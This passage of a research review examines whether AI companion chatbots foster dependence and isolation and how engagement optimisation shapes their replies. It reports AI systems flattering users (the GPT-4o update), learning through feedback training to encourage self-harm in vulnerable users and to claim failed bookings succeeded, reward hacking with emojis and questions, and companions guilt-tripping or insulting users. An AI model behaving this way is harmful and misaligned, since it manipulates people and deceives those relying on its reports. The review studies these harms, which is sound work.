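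Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this does not show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week, for example, might have talked to the chatbot more and felt lonelier because of the breakup. Participants who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it socially, also tended to score higher on dependence and problematic use.

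### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied the chatbot's behaviour more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings outsiders can alter. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking when added to its internal activity. Subtracting the vector makes the replies colder and more formal.

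The researchers multiplied the vector by a number between −1 and +1 to set its strength, so they could give people different doses, as in a drug trial. At the warm end, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own, confided in the user and showed an interest in the relationship.

The 2,028 participants were representative of UK adults. Each talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

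The table compares people who used the relationship-seeking versions with people who used the relationship-avoiding ones. Most differences are in points on a 100-point scale. The two health results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking model |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
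| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Reliance, such as wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions or acting on its advice | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
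| Social health (loneliness and social connectedness) | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The social health result is the closest these trials come to directly testing whether a companion's manner isolates people. The estimate is fairly precise, and its confidence interval allows for at most a tiny average decline over the month. A few people could still have become much more isolated without changing the average much.

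The first five rows are evidence of attachment, but they show only a small effect on reliance. Dependence involves much more than feeling sad when a conversation ends.

Kirk and colleagues nevertheless see an early sign of dependence in how the ratings changed. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the advantage shrank to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations grew, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking models. Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

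The researchers then looked at how each participant changed over time. About 23% came to like the AI less while growing sadder when conversations ended, which the paper calls a signal of "dependency formation". The researchers estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

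That label seems too strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, and people are often sorry when something ends even if they had begun to tire of it. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, about twice the rate in a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation. That suggests some attachment, but the trial did not test whether anyone found it hard to stop or neglected friends to continue.

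Attachment was strongest when the warmth vector was at half strength (+0.5), and people liked the model less at full strength. This fits the experiments on goodbyes, in which a companion's begging made people want to quit the app. Fewer people may therefore become attached to an extremely needy companion than to a moderately warm one.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's manner did. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. People assigned to emotional topics also ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics (−0.06 SD). But they did no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once, so the researchers suggest that they missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

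Memory had little effect, even though participants clearly noticed it. This is surprising, because some of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said that a remembered detail made them feel cared for. Perhaps memory matters more after someone has spent a year sharing their life with a companion than after twenty short conversations. Another explanation, from Kirk and colleagues, is that warmth creates an illusion of memory. People rated the relationship-seeking models as more personalised even when the models had no access to earlier chats.

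The trial tested ordinary adults who spent less than an hour a week with an assigned model, so its results may not hold for a teenager who spends every evening with a character of their own.

### How relief and dependence could go together

AI companions can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as interacting with another person. The relief recurred over a week of use, and feeling heard seemed to explain much of it.

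A longer trial had a less encouraging result. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with nearly 300 first-semester students, led by Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted daily with an AI companion designed to be supportive, and some wrote one sentence a day in a private journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Those who used the companion did no better than those who kept a journal.

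The two findings are compatible if the relief is real but brief. Someone may feel better right after a conversation but be as lonely as before when they fill in a questionnaire two weeks later. Kirk's team measured both kinds of change and found that the relationship-seeking models improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.5 points more than the relationship-avoiding ones did. That benefit shrank over the month and did not appear in the measures of emotional and social health.

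Brief relief from loneliness could lead to dependence much as other habits form. Suppose a man feels lonely on Sunday evenings. He talks to his AI companion and feels better, so he does the same the next Sunday and then on weeknights too. Each conversation helps, but it also removes the discomfort that might have made him ring his brother or join a club. After six months he talks to fewer people, feels lonelier between conversations and needs the companion more.

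The trials support the first part of this account, since people feel better and come to want more AI companionship. They don't show that users then give up seeing other people. The relief could also lead users to see other people more, for instance if a shy person practises difficult conversations with a companion and then finds it easier to go out.

Some studies have found both benefits and harms. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research published in *Psychology & Marketing* in which companions that mimicked emotional intelligence improved users' mental health but could harm their real-world relationships. Both effects were stronger when the companion appeared through augmented reality, which shows it on a screen as if it were in the user's surroundings. The young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance*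 (2026) also described better well-being but less interest in human partners, although interviews can't establish that the companions caused either change.

### Two weeks without AI

The clearest experimental evidence that AI reduces human contact comes from people who mostly didn't use it for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them.

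The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). During the two weeks without AI, they also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Many said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to the AI.

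Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight, and those who expected a fortnight without it to be sociable may have made more effort to socialise. The result for loneliness is also close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a student who asks ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet doesn't ask her flatmate and misses the conversation that might have followed.

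If this is right, a chatbot can reduce someone's contact with other people without being jealous, needy or even friendly. None of the four patterns describes a tool that makes other people less necessary. This would also help explain why Kirk's trial found no effect on social health. The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so if merely using a chatbot reduces contact with other people, it would have done so in both groups.

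### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

In the trials, researchers supplied the chatbots. To see how people behave with companions they have chosen, Nguyen and colleagues analysed conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier survey. They excluded fragments, and also 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-played stories, because what a user writes in a story may not reflect what the user feels. That left 114 conversation histories from 110 people.

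The team used earlier research to list 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. Three to five coders read each transcript, and the team kept a label only if most of the coders agreed on it. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but these behaviours appeared in only 9.8% of users' messages.

The 63.2% figure is not the share of users who are dependent. The table compares eight of the behaviours with the definition of dependence used here.

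| What the user did | Transcripts (out of 114) | Sign of dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | No |
| Shared details of their private life | 35 | No |
| Trusted its personal advice | 22 | Not by itself |
| Turned to it for comfort or emotional support | 16 | Only if the habit is compulsive or exclusive |
| Let it judge emotionally important matters | 13 | Yes, if it happens regularly |
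| Treated it as the only one who could meet their needs | 5 | Yes |
| Said they had no need to talk to other people | 5 | Yes |
| Returned compulsively | 1 | Yes |

The most common behaviour, treating the AI as a genuine companion, hardly suggests a problem, since the coders counted one user who had asked the AI for a story about its "life as a spy". The clearest signs of dependence appeared in five transcripts or fewer. Five transcripts also contained about 61% of all the messages the coders marked, so a few people may be deeply involved while most are not, and an average would not show this.

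The researchers found observable harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%). Most of it was distress within the conversation, such as anger, sadness or hurt. One man told his companion that his wife had cheated on him, and it responded by asking his name. The researchers identified dependency as a harm in six transcripts and found one case of social harm, a divorce.

One of the 12 transcripts showed both an unpleasant companion and a user who relied on it. A woman asked a persona called Gackt for advice about her boyfriend. It kept attributing the problems to her emotional habits, and she said she felt blamed. She continued to confide in it, gave its advice considerable weight and eventually suggested that she and the persona date. This is consistent with belittling making people dependent, but it is a single case. She also said she felt she had no one else to talk to, which might explain why she put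 up with the criticism.

Another companion, Lexa, encouraged its user to seek support from other people. The user took its advice to open up to others and said it helped, although she had also grown strongly attached to Lexa. Attachment to a companion and contact with other people can therefore increase together.

### Why transcripts can miss isolation

Isolation may be more common than one divorce in 114 transcripts suggests, because it happens outside the conversation and users have little reason to mention it. A woman who has stopped going to her weekly choir practice may never tell her companion, so the transcript would have no record of it.

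Many of the histories were also too short to show a gradual change, such as a shrinking circle of friends. Of the 63 people whose exports had usable dates, half had histories spanning 0.1 days (2.4 hours) or less. The average was about 92 days because a few histories were very long.

The coding rules were also cautious. Coders counted a user's mention of loneliness as harm only when something in the conversation linked it to the AI. This was sensible, since otherwise they would have blamed the companion whenever a user mentioned being lonely. But they would miss a user whose companion had slowly displaced their friends unless the user or the companion said so.

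Of the 303 adults in the original survey, 167 agreed to share their chats, and those with the most painful or embarrassing histories may have declined. Removing stories was reasonable for a study of users' feelings, but jealous and controlling characters often appear in stories, so the removed transcripts may have contained some of the behaviour that most resembles restriction.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the companion?

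Surveys cover more people than trials do, but they can't easily separate the effects of companions from the reasons people use them. Loneliness may be the cause of companion use rather than its effect (reverse causation). A widower who downloads Replika a month after his wife's death will look lonelier in a survey than a man who has never used it, even though the app didn't cause his loneliness.

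In Zhang and colleagues' survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, those with smaller social networks were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, though the association was weak (β = −0.03). They were also more willing to tell chatbots personal things. The researchers connect this with social compensation, the idea that people with few human ties look for company elsewhere.

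People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48), especially if they used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. But more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, so heavy use does not seem to be bad for everyone. People who spend hours writing adventure stories may have little in common with those who spend as long looking for a friend. Because the survey questioned people only once, it can't show whether the companionship lowered their well-being or unhappy people wanted more of it.

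*Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website, describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Chatbot use and loneliness may therefore each increase the other. But even a study that follows people over time can't rule out a third cause. A long illness, for example, could keep someone at home for a year, leaving them both lonelier and more inclined to chat with an AI.

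*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* used matching to account for some of these differences. As Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* explains, the researchers examined public posts by nearly 2,000 active Reddit users from the year before and the year after each first mentioned using Replika. They matched these users with similar people and compared how each group's language changed. If everyone on Reddit had become gloomier, both groups would have changed equally.

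In their posts, the Replika users came to write more about loneliness and express more grief, but they also focused more on relationships with other people. One of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, argues that a companion's unfailing support makes human relationships seem demanding by comparison, and that "over time, people stop reaching out."

The posts are not strong enough evidence for that conclusion. Matching can account only for differences that show up in the data, and a recent break-up might not. If the break-up led someone to try Replika, it could also explain why their later posts were sadder. People may also write more about loneliness because they have found a forum where others discuss it.

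The same uncertainty affects research on couples. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30 and found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot as a simulated romantic partner. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* linked such use to less stable relationships and poorer communication, and found that most of these users had not fully told their partners about it. Secrecy could damage a relationship, but people whose partners already ignore them also have more reason to seek affection from an AI and to hide it.

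Users also report harm from companions that are not romantic. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 248,830 Reddit posts for signs of behavioural addiction in the experiences users described. Disruption to daily life, including damage to offline relationships, was more often associated with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%) than with those in other roles. Romantic companions were more often associated with strong attachment and with using the AI to manage one's mood.

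The researchers interpreted posts rather than diagnosing users, and they took only the more popular posts from the very large Character.AI forum. Still, the result is a reason not to use attachment as a measure of harm. A user who adores an AI boyfriend may keep up with friends, while one who consults an AI coach about every decision may lose touch with theirs.

How attached people become also depends on their existing attitudes and tendencies. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk once a week to a generic chatbot. Participants' perceptions of their own companions strongly predicted their perceptions of the new chatbot, and the two had begun to converge by the third week. People who readily bond with chatbots may do so with almost any of them, which makes it harder to attribute their attachment to a particular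 companion's behaviour.

### The missing experiment

None of these trials tested whether a companion that behaves like an abusive partner makes people dependent or isolated. Kirk's team varied warmth, which none of the four patterns covers. De Freitas and colleagues randomised guilt, pleading and restraint in their farewell experiments, but they measured how long people kept messaging, not dependence. The accounts of jealousy, insults and suicide threats come from interviews, screenshots and lawsuits, which have no comparison group.

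No ethics committee should approve such an experiment if the companion threatens to kill itself. Milder behaviours would be easier to justify, such as a companion saying it feels left out when the user mentions a friend. Researchers could also remove the behaviour instead of adding it. They could recruit people who already use a possessive or clingy companion, change half the companions so that they accept goodbyes and respond warmly to news of friends, and leave the rest unchanged.

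The study would need to last months, because friendships rarely fade in four weeks. It would have to measure how often participants saw other people, for example with short daily diaries, and whether they could use the companion less when they wanted to. It would also have to keep following people who quit. Jealous messages may drive many users away, and a study of only those who stayed would miss people who had perhaps gone back to their friends.

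Such a study would also need roughly 3,000 people, split into two equal groups, to have a good chance of detecting a behaviour that harmed one additional person in every 23, which is Kirk and colleagues' estimate for their dependency pattern. That would be expensive for a university. A large companion company could run the study more cheaply with its own users, but its usual measures of engagement would not show whether those users still saw their friends.

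## How does the pursuit of engagement shape what a companion says?

Training a chatbot on engagement or approval can make it flatter users or ask them too many questions. In simulations, it has also produced manipulation. There is much less evidence that such training causes the jealousy, insults and threats that most resemble partner abuse. Those may come from fiction in the training data or from the characters that users write.

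### From revenue to reply

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, such as extra messages. De Freitas and colleagues point out that longer use helps the company under all three. Advertisers pay for attention, so every extra minute is worth something. Subscribers pay the same however long they use the app, so the company mainly needs them to renew. An app that sells messages earns most from people who use up their allowance and buy more.

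Revenue is a poor guide to everyday decisions because it arrives slowly and also depends on prices and marketing, so companies use a measure they can check within days, such as messages per session or the share of users who return the next day. Engineers then test different versions of the model, its prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) or a notification, and keep whichever scores best. Users see only the result, which might be a late-night message that reads "I was just thinking about you."

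Nobody in this chain has to intend manipulation for it to occur. The finance team wants renewals, the analyst wants a metric that predicts them, and the engineer wants to raise that metric.

### An invented example

Suppose a company tests two ways for its companion to answer a goodbye. One is plain ("Good night, sleep well") and the other induces guilt ("I'll just be here on my own, then"). Each version goes to 10,000 subscribers, who each pay $10 at the start of the month and have 30 sessions a month. The figures here are invented.

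| | Plain goodbye | Guilt-inducing goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per session | 20 | 21 |
| Subscribers who cancel each month | 5% | 6% |
| Subscribers left after a year | 5,404 | 4,759 |
| Subscription income over the year | $919,000 | $873,000 |
| Messages over the year | 55.2 million | 55.0 million |

The company will choose the guilt-inducing goodbye if it judges by messages per session, but the plain one if it judges by yearly retention or income. It would probably not notice the problem in a one-week test, because about 119 people would cancel in one group and 143 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

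The source of revenue matters too. If the app made its money from advertising, the two versions would earn almost the same over the year. If the guilt-inducing goodbye added two messages per session instead of one, the version that used it would earn more despite the cancellations.

However, a yearly measure does not always protect users. If guilt made people feel unable to leave, fewer would cancel, and the guilt-inducing goodbye would score better on both measures. The farewell experiments suggest that begging has the opposite effect, at least on people who have just met the companion.

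### Chai's early experiments

Real companies also have to choose what to measure. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* how the companion app Chai used its customers' behaviour to choose its chatbot's replies. They wrote that engagement and entertainment were the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot.

They trained a reward model, a second program that scores possible replies, on records of what users did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user answered it. The chatbot itself did not change, but it now drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

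A 30-day experiment compared three reward models with using none. One predicted whether the user would keep chatting, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
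| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back a month later. The gap in retention between the first two rows is larger than the margins of error, about 4.5 percentage points each. Retention is closer to what a subscription business wants, but Irvine and colleagues call it challenging and expensive to measure because a company has to keep the same chatbot running for the whole period. Companies are therefore strongly tempted to use conversation length instead.

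The paper does not analyse what the winning replies said. They may have been funnier, more romantic or more demanding. In the later farewell study, Chai produced the fewest manipulative replies of the five apps that produced any, so a company can select replies for engagement without getting an especially clingy companion. However, Chai may have changed its methods before that study.

### Training on users' approval

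A company can also train a chatbot on what users say they like, for example by counting thumbs-up ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, had simulated users rate its replies, and retrained it on the ratings over several rounds.

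In one setting, simulated users told a therapist-like chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and gave it better ratings when it supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users easy to influence in this way. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged them to harm themselves, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change.

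Removing the worst conversations from the training data helped in some settings but not in others. In a task about booking tickets, the chatbot originally learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through. After the data was filtered, it instead discouraged people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

The experiment involved no real people, the researchers designed its simulated ratings to be exploitable, and the chatbots were not playing friends or lovers. It shows that manipulation can arise from ratings alone, but not how often this happens in commercial products. It also suggests that auditors who talk to a companion only as ordinary, contented users could miss how it treats someone who is lonely and easily led.

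### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar but milder case occurred in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

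The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. The company decided to trust the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

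*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had prepared many candidate versions, and the company chose one known internally as HH because users preferred it and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too quick to prolong conversations and praise the user, but the company gave more weight to the measurements.

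This case shows more clearly than any other how what a company measures can shape what its model says. Approval ratings pushed the model towards flattery during training. It then did better than other versions in testing, partly because test users preferred it and returned more often. This happened even though OpenAI's own published guidelines discouraged flattery.

The public reaction also showed how little a short test can reveal. Many users complained as soon as the update reached everyone. One jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Withdrawing the update did not remove the problem, because OpenAI restored a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering.

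### Engagement training at Meta

The most detailed recent account comes from Meta, whose users can create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) say they aim to improve two measures of engagement. "Breadth" reflects how regularly people use the characters during a week, and "depth" reflects how much they use them if they use them at all.

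Meta's paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The company trained a reward model on those choices, used it to train the chatbot, and then compared each new version with the old one in a seven-day test on real users. Seven of the eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased both the breadth and depth of engagement, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

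The engineers also tried to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up and whether they would reply within ten minutes. They found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is often flattering them or wishing them good night. A model trained on those ratings would learn to flatter, and the engineers recognised this as the problem OpenAI had run into. They therefore used the two predictions to help choose training examples, but did not train the chatbot to maximise them directly.

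One version, V12, went wrong in a different way. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, yet depth fell by 2.9%. V12 had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model instead of replies that pleased users, and it used far too many emojis. Meta then treated any figure above 65% as a warning.

Engagement tests can therefore catch some excesses, because irritating chatbots lose users, but not harm that leaves engagement unchanged or raises it. Meta checked its models for safety, preachiness and needless refusals, among other things, but none of the measures that Nie and colleagues list shows whether users slept less or saw fewer friends.

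### Questions and declarations of love

Chen and Hiniker's participants said their companions ended nearly every exchange with a question. An experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) suggests how training could produce that habit. The experiment trained a chatbot on conversations with simulated patients, using a reward model to score its replies. The scores kept rising, but after an initial improvement the chatbot did worse on MindEval, a separate test of how well it handled such conversations.

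One trick the model learned was to ask several questions in a single reply. It did this when the researchers trained it one reply at a time, and training it over several turns did not prevent it. The reward model scored replies on how good they seemed, not on how long people stayed, so a companion may ask too many questions even if its company never trained it to prolong conversations.

Optimizing a companion for longer conversations would plausibly favor declarations of love. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the logs it studied, a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. When the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer.

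These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation are probably more likely to turn it towards romance. The logs also come from unusually intense users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. But a company that selects for length will keep romantic versions of its companion if they have longer conversations in a randomised test, even if it doesn't know why.

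Competition for attention can have worse effects in other settings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The models were writing for an audience, so the result is only indirect evidence about private conversations with a companion.

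### Fiction and user-written characters

None of these experiments produced a companion that acted like a jealous boyfriend or threatened suicide. A simpler explanation for such behavior is that the model is playing a character, drawing on the possessive lovers in the fiction it was trained on. The companion that threatened suicide, for instance, was based on a mentally ill character from a book.

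Better models may make controlling behavior more common. Meta's engineers cut the share of replies that broke a character's instructions from 26.6% to 5.8%, so that characters would keep to the personalities their creators had given them. This improves most characters, but one described as controlling would behave that way more consistently unless a safety filter stopped it.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also make a chatbot more likely to repeat their style. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise a reply's score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply because it was copying the style of earlier messages. One jealous remark could likewise make another more likely, especially if the user responds with jealousy too.

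Fiction in the training data and the pursuit of engagement may both shape what a companion says. Irvine and colleagues found that training Chai's chatbot on ordinary conversations made it bland, while training it on novels made it more captivating. A companion may therefore take on the melodrama of fiction because it holds people's attention. A company that recommends its most-used characters could also promote a possessive one that it did not write.

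Researchers with access to a company's models could test whether a companion's jealousy comes from engagement training or from the character it is told to play. They would have the model play the same two characters, one neutral and one possessive, before and after the training. If the neutral character became jealous only after training, the training would be the cause. If only the possessive character was jealous, and equally so before and after, the jealousy would come from the role.

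Without such a test, the most likely explanation depends on the behaviour. Follow-up questions and constant agreement appear across many products, including general-purpose chatbots that aren't playing a dramatic character, and experiments show how training can produce both. Threats and insults are rarer and seem to come mostly from particular characters, so role-play explains them better. The pleading replies to goodbyes could come from either training or role-play.

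### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Chen and Hiniker's idea of a relationship-based deceptive pattern avoids some of this difficulty, because it concerns what a design does to users and who benefits. Such designs exploit people's habits, including smoothing over awkward moments, making up after quarrels and looking after those who seem to need it.

The BIMOBIMO companion that picked fights is a good example, since its user had to pay for the messages she needed to make up with it. Chen and Hiniker also mention older cases, such as apps whose on-screen characters press users to do something, and dating services that sent teasing notices such as "someone likes you" to sell subscriptions. Match Group, which owns several dating services, came under a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission over such practices.

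*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader category, "engagement and behavioral manipulation", for output that steers people towards prolonged, repeated or unintended use. A companion that begs a user to stay fits both descriptions. One that says it has a secret to tell fits the broader category more easily, because curiosity would also work on a stranger.

Both categories can include declarations of love, which the four patterns of abuse leave out, but neither covers an insult that makes the user quit.

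Applying the idea still requires someone to judge what is in the user's own interest. A man who stays up until two talking to his companion may regret it in the morning, or it may have been the best evening of his week. Manipulation by a companion is also harder to ban than older deceptive designs, such as a manipulative button that a regulator can order a company to remove. A language model can express the same pressure in thousands of ways, so banning particular sentences would achieve little if the company kept rewarding the model for whatever made people stay.

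### What companies have disclosed

Chai and Meta have published their engagement targets. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Often it does, but people also return to things they would like to give up, and the two kinds of return look the same in a count of visits.

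The same investigation found that return visits had become an important measure by April 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that tracking usage had been controversial inside OpenAI when he introduced it in 2023. In October 2025, after the company released a safer and less flattering model, he told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

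The growth target shows commercial pressure against a change OpenAI had made for safety. It does not prove that anyone chose to make the chatbot more manipulative, and by then OpenAI had added reminders to take breaks and begun testing for flattery. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

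*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes that companion companies rarely disclose what they reward in training. It instead uses real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to estimate how each typically responds when a user reveals something painful. These estimates make the products comparable, but they don't show whether a consistent habit of agreeing with users comes from engagement training, approval ratings or the prompt.

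Regulators can demand the missing information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters. The orders are part of a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, so they are not accusations. Holyoak, a commissioner who had pushed for the study, said that companies' own employees might have warned them they were doing too little to protect young users.

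Lawsuits could reveal more, since American courts can make a company hand over internal documents. The most useful documents would be the results of tests comparing versions of a companion, along with the measure the company used to choose between them. These would show whether the company found that a clingier version kept people using it longer, and what it did next.

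## Where does the comparison with an abusive partner fail?

The comparison fails most clearly on fear and responsibility. An AI companion can't hit anyone or lock a door, and the character that begs or insults is separate from the business that profits. The companion's lack of intent is a less important difference, at least when the behaviour is serious and repeated. The comparison also understates the concern in a few ways, because a companion, unlike a human partner, is available at every hour and can be used to test a sentence on thousands of people.

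### Intent

Murphy and Hoover's definition of abuse requires an intention to cause emotional harm, so under it an AI companion might never be abusive, whatever it wrote. A man who tells his wife every night that she is useless usually knows that it hurts. A language model may write the same sentence because it fits its assigned character, and there is no good evidence that it intends to hurt anyone. The company may not intend harm either, since it can end up with a clingy companion by keeping the version people use most.

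O'Leary's recurrence rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on motive, so a nightly insult can count whether it comes from a husband or an app.

Psychologists seem to judge abuse in a similar way. For *Defining Psychological Abuse of Husbands Toward Wives*, Diane Follingstad and Dana DeHart sent a survey to 1,000 members of the American Psychological Association, and 449 returned it. The survey covered 102 things a husband might do to his wife, and each psychologist rated half of them.

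Most of the psychologists agreed that 27 of the acts were almost always abusive, whatever the context. These included a husband threatening to disfigure his wife, depriving her of sleep and making her beg to use the car. The psychologists agreed less about the other 75 and relied more on context to judge them. They preferred to consider how often and for how long the husband did something rather than what he intended or how threatened his wife felt.

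However, the psychologists gave more weight to intent and the wife's sense of threat when they could imagine a reasonable, harmless explanation for the husband's behavior. For example, a man who moves his wife far from her family may want to isolate her, or he may have found a job in another city.

Much of what companions do falls under this exception. A question at the end of every message may be meant to prolong the conversation, or it may just be polite. Repetition alone doesn't show which explanation is right in such cases, because a friendly companion would repeat itself too.

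For a companion's milder behaviour, it makes more sense to ask what the company knew. A company that never foresaw a character's jealousy did not intend it, but if the company then receives a hundred complaints about the jealousy and changes nothing, it can no longer say it didn't know.

The survey is only a rough guide to companions because it is more than 25 years old and the psychologists were judging husbands. Psychologists have also rated the same acts as more abusive when a husband does them than when a wife does, so their judgement depends partly on who is acting. Researchers could measure this effect for companions by showing psychologists identical messages, some labelled as a partner's and some as a companion's.

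### Aims

GoodTherapy describes spousal abuse as ways one partner controls or manipulates the other. An abuser usually wants to control one particular person. An abusive husband wants his wife at home, and another woman's company would not make up for her absence.

A controlling partner may see a woman's friends as a threat. A company that sells an AI companion wants time or money, and it doesn't much matter which user provides them. It loses nothing if a subscriber also has a husband and a busy social life, as long as she renews. She may even be an ideal customer, since she costs little to serve and has no reason to cancel.

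But a company can take people away from their friends without wanting to, because people have only so many free hours. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised experiment by Jiang and colleagues which found that, for some groups, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with other people. The company's interests conflict most with its users' friendships when it earns more for every extra minute or message.

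A company that makes AI companions may have aims closer to a romance fraudster's than to a jealous partner's. Chen and Hiniker discuss the UK's Online Fraud Charter of 2023, which describes scammers who convince people that they are in a genuine relationship and then make emotional requests for money. Such a scammer uses affection to get money, can have many targets at once, and needn't care who else those targets see.

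The comparison with romance fraud is also flawed, because fraud victims pay after being deceived about who the other person is, while most users of AI companions know they are paying for a chatbot and get the conversation they paid for. Romance fraud helps explain a chatbot's early declarations of love and appeals for money, but not its insults or displays of jealousy, which can drive paying customers away.

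### Persona and company

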